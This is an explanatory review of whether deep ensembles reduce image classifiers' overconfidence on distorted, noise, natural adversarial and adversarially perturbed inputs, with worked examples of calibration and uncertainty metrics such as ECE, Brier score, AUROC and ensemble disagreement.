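# Do ensembles reduce overconfidence on adversarial and natural adversarial inputs, and how is it measured?

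## Background: overconfidence, averaging, and the kinds of difficult input

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and gives every class a probability. The highest of those probabilities is the classifier's confidence. People use it to decide whether to act on a prediction or pass the picture to a person, so it should match how often the predictions are right. Many networks are overconfident, which means that their confidence is too high. For example, fewer than 95% of the predictions they make with 95% confidence are right. Overconfidence tends to get worse on pictures unlike those in the training data. An old and simple remedy is to train several networks separately and average their probabilities. Together the networks are called an ensemble, and each network is a member.

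### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, a score. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential in the softmax makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling every score changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the prediction and the accuracy do not change, but the confidence rises to 0.87. The softmax does not ensure that the scale of the scores reflects how often the network is right.

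*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) gives the usual standard for good calibration, which is that predictions made with probability 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. This standard applies to groups of predictions, so one wrong answer at 95% confidence doesn't show that a network is miscalibrated. A calibrated network gets one in twenty such predictions wrong. If only 700 of a thousand predictions at that level were right, the network would be overconfident. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A classifier that ignores the image and always outputs the overall frequency of each class is useless for telling images apart, but Wu and Gales point out that it is perfectly calibrated.

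Networks are overconfident partly because of how they are trained. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once the network classifies a training picture correctly, training can lower this loss further by enlarging the weights, and with them the scores. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) identifies this growth in confidence as a key cause of poor calibration. In its experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the predicted probabilities became steadily more peaked during training, even on test pictures that the network got wrong.

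Regularisation pushes the other way. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for the network's weights, θ₀ for the values the penalty pulls them towards, and λ for the strength of the penalty. When θ₀ is zero, this is L2 regularisation, or weight decay. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) explains that weight decay changes the scale of the scores, much like dividing them all by a constant before the softmax. With very little decay the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and more decay makes them smoother. In the experiments in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), less weight decay likewise worsened the calibration of a 110-layer network. At the time, the leading models on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, had cut their weight decay by a factor of ten.

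Networks can also be overconfident far from the training data. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, making the network piecewise linear. If an input moves far enough in one direction, it reaches a region where every score is a straight-line function of the distance travelled. The gap between the top score and the rest then generally grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that confidence can become arbitrarily high in this way. Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not settle what happens on any given photograph, but it shows that confidence does not necessarily fall as inputs become less like the training data.

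Much of this evidence comes from older networks, and some newer ones are underconfident on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image architectures with three established ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were right more often than their confidence implied. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise caution that overconfidence is not always the main failure. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and two further sets of photographs. These unfamiliar data generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, though much less in the newer ones. An underconfident network can therefore look better calibrated on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, because, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural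 Networks* (2021) explains, the two opposite errors offset each other. Testers therefore have to measure whether their particular networks are overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence also occurs outside image classification. The language-model agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) overestimated the success of software patches, whether they judged their own model's work or another's.

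### Why averaging lowers confidence

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the method that most later work follows. They trained each member, five by default, on the whole training set with different random starting weights and a different random order of the data, then averaged the members' probabilities with equal weight. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, explain the intuition behind such methods, which is that the members' predictions agree where there is training data and differ elsewhere.

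What the averaging does to confidence takes two lines to prove. Let M be the number of members, let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let c be the class with the highest average. No member gives c more than it gives its own top class, so

ensemble confidence = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k) = average confidence of the members.

The two sides are equal only if every member ranks c first or tied for first. Wu and Gales state the same inequality for groups of inputs. So an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident only where they disagree about the top class.

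Suppose an ensemble has five members that each classify an input into one of two classes with a confidence of 0.99. If all five rank the same class first, the ensemble's confidence is also 0.99, so averaging does not reduce it. If one member ranks the other class first, the ensemble's confidence is (4 × 0.99 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.794. If the members split three to two, it is (3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.598. The members' average confidence is 0.99 in all three cases.

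Disagreement alone can lower an ensemble's confidence only so far. With five members, the ensemble's top probability is always at least one fifth of the most confident member's. If all five have a top probability of 0.99, the ensemble's cannot fall below 0.198, even if each member picks a different class. In a ten-class problem, a classifier with no information about the answer should give each class 0.1. To get that low, the individual members have to become less confident, which regularisation can help with. But Pearce and colleagues observe that pulling every member's weights towards zero also pulls the members towards the same solution, which removes some of the disagreement that an ensemble needs. Their alternative, the anchored ensemble, draws a different random θ₀ for each member and keeps that member's weights near it.

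The inequality concerns average confidence, but many experiments instead report the high-confidence proportion, which is the share of inputs on which confidence reaches a threshold, usually 90%. Ensembling can raise this proportion without changing average confidence. Suppose that five members all rank the same class first on every image in a test set. On each image, four have a confidence of 0.91 and one has 0.88, with the members taking equal turns at 0.88. Each member then has an average confidence of 0.904 and reaches the 90% threshold on 80% of the images. The ensemble has a confidence of 0.904 on every image, so it reaches the threshold on all of them.

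Whether an ensemble can reach the 90% threshold also depends on its size. A member that ranks another class first must give the ensemble's top class a probability below 0.5. In a five-member ensemble, one such member keeps the average below (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, so the ensemble can reach 90% only when all its members rank the same class first. With ten members the limit is (9 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.95, so the ensemble can still reach 90% if the other nine are nearly certain. High-confidence proportions from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not quite comparable.

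The inequality compares an ensemble only with its own members, so a single network trained differently can still be less confident than the ensemble. When Pearce and colleagues gave CIFAR pictures to clothing classifiers, an ensemble of five unregularised networks reached 90% confidence on 30% of them, compared with 14% for a single regularised network.

Lower confidence does not always mean better calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) use a score for two-class problems that is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. They show that averaging lowers the score by the mean squared difference between the members' probabilities, taken over all pairs. If calibrated members differ at all, their ensemble therefore scores below zero. Any spread in the probabilities lowers the score,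 even when every member has the same top class and the confidence, as defined above, does not change. Averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are calibrated or underconfident. In one of their tests, the members were trained on mixup data, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels and tends to produce underconfident networks. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 5 percentage points for single models to 9 for the ensemble.

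This partly explains why the literature on ensembles and calibration looks contradictory. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined that contradiction in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on realistic changes such as a new scanner or a new region. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever calibration method they combined it with. That fits the account above, at least for the shifted data. If a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, a method that can only lower confidence will usually move it in the right direction.

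### Four kinds of difficult input

Averaging reduces overconfidence on a difficult input only if separately trained networks disagree about it. Whether they disagree and how confident the prediction should be both depend partly on whether the input has a right answer among the classes and whether somebody chose or constructed it with knowledge of a model.

| Kind of input | Right answer among the classes? | Chosen with knowledge of a model? | Appropriate confidence |
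|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted image | Usually | No | The accuracy on images with that distortion |
| Noise image | No | No | The same for every class: 1/K with K classes |
| Natural adversarial image | In some collections | Yes, by selection | The accuracy on such images, or near 1/K where no class is right |
| Adversarial perturbation | Yes, that of the original image | Yes, by computation | That of the original image, if the prediction is still right; otherwise low |

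A distorted image is a test image after a fixed change, such as a rotation, a blur, or an inversion of its pixel values. A shoe on its side is still a shoe, so high confidence is fine if the network still recognises it. A low high-confidence proportion on distorted images therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is doing well, because accuracy matters too. The table has "usually" because some distortions make the original label wrong, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down so that it becomes a 9.

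Noise images consist of random pixels and have no right answer, so there is no accuracy to compare confidence with. Any confidence above an even spread across the classes is unjustified. In the clothing experiment by Pearce and colleagues, where the networks learned eight classes, the appropriate confidence is 0.125. The same applies to other out-of-distribution inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a frog given to a clothing classifier. An ensemble might reduce overconfidence here, because nobody picked the noise to produce the same error in every member, and the training data gives the members no common answer to converge on.

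Natural adversarial images are unmodified photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two collections of them, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-A contains photographs of objects from the ordinary ImageNet classes. People label about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, a standard network, managed about 2%. A calibrated network with that accuracy would report about 2% confidence. ImageNet-O contains photographs of things outside those classes, so the right response is always low confidence.

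These photographs are a harder case for averaging than noise. Hendrycks and colleagues selected them with one network architecture and found that other architectures failed on them too, which suggests that the networks share weaknesses. If all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, the average is as confident as they are. But two networks can misclassify the same photograph and pick different wrong classes, in which case averaging still lowers confidence. How often that happens has to be measured by experiment.

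An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes from a model in order to mislead it. The image usually looks the same to a person, so its correct label has not changed, and an ideal classifier would keep its prediction and confidence. Calibration is an awkward target when a classifier can't meet that ideal. If every attack succeeds, accuracy is zero and no confidence above zero is calibrated, but with K classes the top probability is always at least 1/K. Low confidence is then useful mainly as a warning. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can provide that warning, but an attacker who knows all the members can look for a change that moves them all to the same wrong class. An uncertainty attack targets the model's uncertainty estimate and need not change the predicted class.

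These four combinations are not the only ones. Hendrycks and colleagues mention work on random noise that an attacker has optimised against a classifier. Such an image has no correct label but is still an attack, so a classifier that handles ordinary noise well may not handle this kind well.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Authors do not use these words consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues, following Goodfellow and colleagues, define an adversarial example as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the word in the same sense, but they add perturbed images to the training data to smooth the predicted probabilities. A mention of "adversarial training" in a paper on ensembles therefore does not mean that anyone tested the ensemble under attack.

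Pearce and colleagues use the term quite differently. Their detailed results for Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, include a group of columns headed "Natural Adversarial", which covers rotated, flipped and inverted pictures of clothes. A second group, "Pure Adversarial", covers two sorts of random image. They made one by drawing every pixel from a normal distribution, and the other by setting roughly one pixel in 200 to a large value and the rest to zero. Neither group involved an attacker or used a network to make or select the images. In the terms of the table above, the first group consists of distorted images and the second of noise images. The main text of the paper uses better names for the two groups, "Distort" and "Noise".

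The labels can be misread in two ways. The rotated clothes are not equivalent to the photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues, which were collected because a network fails on them, since the clothes include many images that a network may classify correctly. More seriously, the "pure adversarial" images are random pixels, so the anchored ensemble's reaching 90% confidence on only 0.6% of them does not show that it resists attack.

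## Choosing the measures

The anchored ensemble's 0.6% is the proportion of its predictions made with high confidence. A low proportion is good on noise, where high confidence is always wrong. It means much less on images that have a right answer, because a model can lower it without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Testers also need other measures, and the right ones depend on the kind of input.

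To see the differences, suppose a tester shows ten distorted images to three models. Each model classifies five correctly and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Model | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.95 on six images, four right | 0.60 on four images, one right |
| Ensemble | 0.92 on three images, all right | 0.55 on seven images, two right |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 0.80 on six images, four right | 0.45 on four images, one right |

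Temperature scaling is a cheap way to change a network's confidence after training. It divides every score by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. T is usually chosen to give the lowest negative log-likelihood (defined below) on labelled images held out from training. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change the predictions, so accuracy stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg say this kind of correction improves calibration only on data like the training data, and they list as a drawback that it works less well on shifted data.

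Temperature scaling is a useful comparison for an ensemble because it lowers confidence without adding information about individual images. With two classes, it cannot change which of two images gets the higher confidence. With more classes it sometimes can, because the result also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes, but in the example the order of the two groups of images doesn't change.

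### High-confidence proportion

Let cᵢ be the model's confidence on image i, n the number of images and τ the threshold. The high-confidence proportion is

HCP(τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ τ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. At a threshold of 0.9 the single network scores 0.6, the ensemble 0.3 and the scaled network 0.

The measure needs no labels, so it suits noise images. However, any loss of confidence improves the score, and a network that gave every class the same probability on every input, including ordinary photographs, would score a perfect zero. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Scaling lowered the network's higher confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 and its score from 0.6 to 0, but a reduction to 0.91 would have left the score at 0.6. A tester can guard against both problems by reporting several thresholds and giving the same proportions for ordinary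 test images. If the proportion falls as much on ordinary images as on strange ones, the model has only become less confident in general.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b is the share that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. With one bin for each confidence level, the single network's error is 0.6 × |0.667 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.60| = 0.31. The error is 0.21 for the ensemble and 0.16 for the scaled network.

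Hendrycks and colleagues use the root-mean-square (RMS) version instead:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b / n) · (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Squaring gives a few large gaps more weight than many small ones. The three models score 0.31, 0.23 and 0.16.

Neither formula distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The ensemble is slightly underconfident on the three images it classifies correctly with 0.92 confidence and badly overconfident on the other seven. To tell which one dominates, a tester can subtract accuracy from mean confidence, which needs no bins. This signed gap is 0.31 for the single network and 0.16 for each of the other two. However, overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others in this measure.

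Much of the recent dispute over calibration error is about binning. Ideally, a tester would compare each confidence level with the accuracy at exactly that level, but models rarely give two images the same confidence, so testers group predictions with similar confidence into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 80% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error, although each half is off by 0.18. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also warns that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration.

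Narrow bins make calibration error look larger than it is, because each bin holds few images. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten images a confidence of 0.9, chance alone will put the measured accuracy 0.07 away from 0.9 on average. With a thousand images, the average gap is 0.008. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance, and reports that bins holding equal numbers of predictions are less biased than bins of equal width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that ECE falls as the number of test images grows, even if the model's calibration does not change. A model's calibration on a small set of difficult photographs can therefore look worse than it is when compared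 with its calibration on a large ordinary test set.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, object that the binned estimate is biased upwards and inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the true value even with unlimited data. Their alternative has no bins. It fits a function that corrects the model's probabilities, then measures how far the correction lowers the loss on images held out from the fitting:

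calibration error = loss of the model − loss after the best possible correction

A calibrated model needs no correction. A fitted correction can at most match the best possible one, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true error. Berta and colleagues also show that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in a very simple setting. Testers therefore have to choose between an estimate that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low, and reporting both is sensible when the test set is small. Berta and colleagues' method can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

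*V-ECE* improves the estimate of calibration error, but Wu and Gales note that a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated, and no estimator can change that. In the ten-image example, a model that always reported 0.5 would beat the other three, but its confidence would not help in deciding which answers to trust.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends proper scoring rules instead. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The two common ones for classifiers are

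Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where yᵢₖ is 1 if k is the right class for image i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability given to the right class. Lower is better for both.

The example gives only the confidence, so the calculation here uses a two-outcome version of the Brier score, which treats the confidence as a forecast of whether the prediction is right. The score is the mean of (cᵢ − rᵢ)², where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The single network scores 0.31, the ensemble 0.19 and the scaled network 0.24. The single network does worse than an uninformative forecast of 0.5 every time, which would score 0.25.

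The ensemble now beats the scaled network because the score measures more than calibration. The expected value of any proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder. For the Brier score here, the remainder is the average of acc × (1 − acc) over the confidence levels. This average is small when the model gives its right and wrong answers different confidence levels.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration part | Remainder |
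|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration part of the score and left the rest unchanged. When confidence varies continuously, computing the calibration part requires estimating the accuracy at each confidence level, which is the problem *V-ECE* addresses. Only the total score avoids this problem. The label "binning-free", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the calibration part, is therefore somewhat overstated.

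A model can lower its Brier score by becoming more accurate while its calibration gets worse, so a lower score does not show that overconfidence has fallen. NLL has no upper limit. An image whose right class gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the sum, and one at 0.000001 adds 13.8, whereas no image can add more than 2 to the Brier sum. On photographs that models nearly always get wrong, a few extreme predictions can therefore dominate the NLL. Neither score applies to noise images, which have no right class.

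### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

People often use confidence only to decide which predictions to accept. For that purpose the values don't matter, only the order. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures the order directly. The curve plots the share of right answers that a threshold accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals a probability:

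AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

where c_right is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and c_wrong that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

The example has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The single network has higher confidence in the right answer in 12 pairs and equal confidence in both answers in 11. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70. The ensemble ranks 15 pairs correctly and ties in 10, which gives 0.80. The scaled network ranks the same pairs correctly and has the same ties as the single network, so its AUROC is also 0.70.

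Testers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones. A score that does this well may still be poor at spotting ordinary mistakes, and the model may still be overconfident. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.998 on every noise image and 0.999 on every ordinary image would have a perfect AUROC for detecting noise, despite being nearly certain about every image.

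The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common the inputs of interest are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are out-of-distribution, and recall is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 80% of out-of-distribution inputs and 10% of ordinary ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its precision is 0.8 / 0.9 = 89%. If only one input in a hundred is out-of-distribution, its precision is 7%. AUROC is the same in both cases. The chance level of AUPR is the share of inputs that belong to the class of interest (about 16.7% in the ImageNet-O test), so an AUPR of 20% can be better than chance in one test and much worse than chance in another. AUPR also changes if the tester treats the ordinary inputs as the class of interest, so reports should state which class was used.

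Selective prediction turns the ordering into a policy. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, define its two quantities for a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold θ:

coverage = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ > θ]

selective risk = Σᵢ eᵢ · 1[cᵢ > θ] / Σᵢ 1[cᵢ > θ]

Here eᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the selective risk is the error rate among the images the model answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve, AURC, is the mean selective risk over all coverages, and a lower AURC is better.

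Hendrycks and colleagues plot accuracy instead of risk against coverage, which they call the response rate. Their response rate accuracy curve is equivalent to an accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under it is called AURRA. If every error counts the same, AURRA is one minus AURC. Average selective accuracy is the mean accuracy over a range of coverages, and it equals AURRA when the range runs from 0 to 1.

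In the example, AURRA is 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.62 for both the single network and the scaled network. These scores average accuracy over response rates from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, with ties broken at random. A user who wanted answers for only three of the ten images would get three correct answers from the ensemble and an average of two from either the single or the scaled network.

These areas depend on both accuracy and how well confidence orders the answers. With five of ten answers right, a perfect ordering would give an AURRA of 0.82 and the worst possible ordering 0.18. Galil and El-Yaniv describe such a worst case for an ImageNet classifier. If the classifier were more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, a user who accepted only the most confident 22% would get only errors, although overall accuracy would be unchanged. The range shrinks when accuracy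 is very low. On a large test set with accuracy a, the highest possible AURRA is a × (1 − ln a). At DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, that maximum is just under 0.10, so differences in AURRA there may reflect accuracy more than the quality of the confidence.

All the results for the ten images together are as follows.

| Measure | Better | Single network | Ensemble | Scaled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
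| High-confidence proportion at 0.9 | Lower | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0** |
| ECE | Lower | 0.31 | 0.21 | **0.16** |
| RMS calibration error | Lower | 0.31 | 0.23 | **0.16** |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.31 | **0.19** | 0.24 |
| NLL | Lower | 0.95 | **0.54** | 0.67 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | Higher | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| AURRA | Higher | 0.62 | **0.73** | 0.62 |

A tester who reported only the high-confidence proportion and a calibration error would prefer the scaled network, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before scaling. A reduction in either measure therefore doesn't show that an ensemble does more than dividing a single network's logits by a constant would.

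### Entropy and the disagreement between members

Confidence is not the only possible score. Entropy takes the whole prediction into account. For the averaged probabilities p̄ₖ of an ensemble it is

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. For the eight clothing classes in the experiment by Pearce and colleagues, the maximum is 2.08 nats, which is the ideal value on noise. Testers should also state what they averaged, because averaging the members' scores instead of their probabilities gives a different confidence, as Gillis and Trappenberg note.

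High entropy has two possible causes. The image itself may be ambiguous, or the members may disagree because the training data did not settle the answer. The literature calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and a standard formula separates them:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The average entropy of the M members represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The remainder is the members' disagreement, called mutual information because it estimates how much knowing the right label would reveal about which network weights are correct.

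In the earlier two-class example, five members each give 99% probability to one class and split three to two. The averaged probabilities are 0.598 and 0.402, with an entropy of 0.674 nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.056, so the disagreement is 0.618. If all five members instead assign 0.598 to the same class, the averaged prediction and its entropy are identical, but the disagreement is zero. Any measure that uses only the averaged prediction therefore gives both ensembles the same score.

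In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) explain that an attack detector that uses entropy will raise a false alarm on a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, because the digit has high entropy but low disagreement. They also point out that disagreement can never exceed total entropy, so an attacker who lowers the entropy by pushing the averaged probability of one class towards 1 also limits how high disagreement can be. With two classes and an averaged confidence of 0.99, disagreement cannot be more than 0.056 nats, whatever the individual members predict.

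The formula's result depends on the members' confidence as well as their votes. If the same five members split three to two with a confidence of 0.70 each, the total entropy is 0.690, the average member entropy is 0.611 and the disagreement is only 0.079. Temperature scaling the members with T at about 5.4 would produce this change from the original case. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes separate adjustments for the two parts, acknowledges that no calibration method can change one without affecting the other. Disagreement values are therefore hard to compare between ensembles with different temperatures or amounts of regularisation.

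Some researchers prefer to compare the members in pairs. Gillis and Trappenberg review a measure that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), over all pairs of members' predictions p and q. It doesn't use the averaged prediction, but it has no upper limit. In the five-member example, increasing the members' confidence from 99% to 99.9% raises the disagreement from 0.618 to 0.665 and the pairwise measure from 2.16 to 3.31. A bounded variant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, removes this instability but loses some sensitivity. Pairwise comparison doesn't solve the problem of unsure members either. When their confidence falls from 99% to 70%, the pairwise measure falls by a factor of 13 and the disagreement by a factor of 8.

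There is a more basic dispute about what an ensemble's disagreement measures. Jain and Bates (2025) defend disagreement as a measure in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They retrain networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data and prove that the resulting disagreement approaches the true mutual information as the data grow. They then split it into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to random starting weights and data order. An ordinary ensemble captures only the second part, but that part was larger in their experiments.

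*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that ensemble disagreement can completely miss the true mutual information. Its construction has only two possible inputs. All the training examples use input 0, whose labels are coin flips, while the label of input 1 is a fixed but unknown bit. The training examples carry no information about that bit, however many there are, so the true mutual information at input 1 stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats. A single label for input 1 would reduce it to zero. In one training regime, all the ensemble members converge on the same prediction and their disagreement falls to zero. In another, closer to an ordinary ensemble, the spread between members is only noise left over from the starting weights, and a training parameter sets its scale.

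Both papers trace an ensemble's disagreement to randomness in training, but they make different assumptions. Jain and Bates assume that the network can represent the true relationship and that enough data would identify it. In that case, the mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Young studies inputs that the training data give no information about. Noise images and other out-of-distribution inputs look more like Young's case. For these inputs, a tester has no good reason to read 0.6 nats of disagreement as an amount of missing knowledge, but can still use disagreement as a score and check with AUROC whether it separates the inputs that matter from the rest.

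### Average case and worst case

Every measure so far is an average over a fixed set of images. For distorted and noise images that is appropriate, because nobody chose the distortion with the model in mind. Given a loss L, which could be the error rate or NLL, the tester computes

average-case loss = (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

An attacker chooses each image after studying the model, so the relevant quantity is

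worst-case loss = (1/n) Σᵢ max L(x′, yᵢ), over all x′ in S(xᵢ)

where S(xᵢ) is the set of changed images that the attacker may use, for example all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

A model can do well on randomly changed images and fail completely on images changed by an attacker. Suppose one in ten thousand allowed changes to an image fools the model. A tester who tries a thousand random changes has about a 90% chance of finding none that fool it, while an attacker who follows the model's gradients may find one in a few steps.

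The two quantities also have to be estimated differently. A tester can make an average more precise by adding images, but has to search for the maximum, and an attack that stops early understates the damage. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports a network that kept 40.7% accuracy against a 10-step attack but only 0.3% against a 50-step one. Certified measures give the opposite bound, a proven limit on how much damage any allowed change can do.

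The most harmful attack also depends on the measure. An attack that maximises errors may not do the most damage to the ranking of predictions by confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack to ruin this ranking while leaving every prediction unchanged. A tester has to try an attack designed to worsen the risk-coverage curve before claiming that the curve holds up under attack.

Natural adversarial images fall between the two cases. They were chosen to fool particular networks, and the set has been fixed since. A score on them is an average over hard images. It does not estimate how often such images occur in use, or measure the worst case for a model that was not used to select them.

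### A minimal set for each kind of input

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend several complementary measures, since good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour on shifted data. The measures below are roughly the minimum needed to answer the questions about each kind of input.

| Kind of input | Measures to report |
|---|---|
| Distorted image | Accuracy; mean confidence minus accuracy; Brier score; AUROC for right against wrong answers |
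| Noise image | High-confidence proportion at several thresholds; mean entropy beside its maximum, log K; AUROC against ordinary images |
| Natural adversarial image with a right class | Accuracy; RMS calibration error; AURRA beside the highest value possible at that accuracy |
| Natural adversarial image with no right class | High-confidence proportion; AUPR against ordinary images, with its chance level |
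| Adversarial perturbation | Accuracy under attack; mean confidence on the wrong answers; AURC under an attack aimed at confidence |

The tester should report results separately for each type and strength of image distortion. Otherwise, a model that is underconfident under mild blur and overconfident under severe blur can show a signed gap near zero. The Brier score penalizes both errors, and AUROC shows whether an improvement exceeds what temperature scaling could achieve.

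For noise and for photographs with no right class, each measure also requires results on ordinary images. The proportion of high-confidence predictions requires them because a model with low confidence on every input scores well on it. Detection measures require them because they assess how well a score separates the two kinds of input. Disagreement among an ensemble's members is worth adding as a second detection score, since it can be calculated from the predictions they have already made.

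Results on adversarial perturbations are hard to interpret without details of the attack. The tester should state the maximum size of the perturbation, the number of attack steps, and whether the attack used every member of the ensemble or only one. If low confidence or high disagreement is used to detect adversarial inputs, the attack has to try to evade detection as well as change the predicted class.

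## Building the ensemble and the models to compare it with

Besides averaging predictions, an ensemble usually differs from a single network in compute and accuracy, and often in regularisation. Any of these differences could explain lower confidence. To attribute lower confidence to averaging, a tester needs to know how the ensemble was trained and have comparison models that rule out the other explanations.

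### The standard recipe

Most tests start from the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues:

1. Pick a network that outputs class probabilities and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy.
2. Start each of the M members from its own random weights.
3. Train every member separately on the whole training set, in its own random order. The members do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
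4. For each new input, average the members' probabilities with equal weight.

Older methods often trained each member on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Because such a sample repeats some examples, it contains only about 63% of the distinct ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse. Measurements by Jain and Bates suggest that ensembles without it lose less than half of the possible disagreement between members. Across four classification tasks, varying the training data produced 0.21 to 0.55 times as much disagreement as varying the starting weights and data order.

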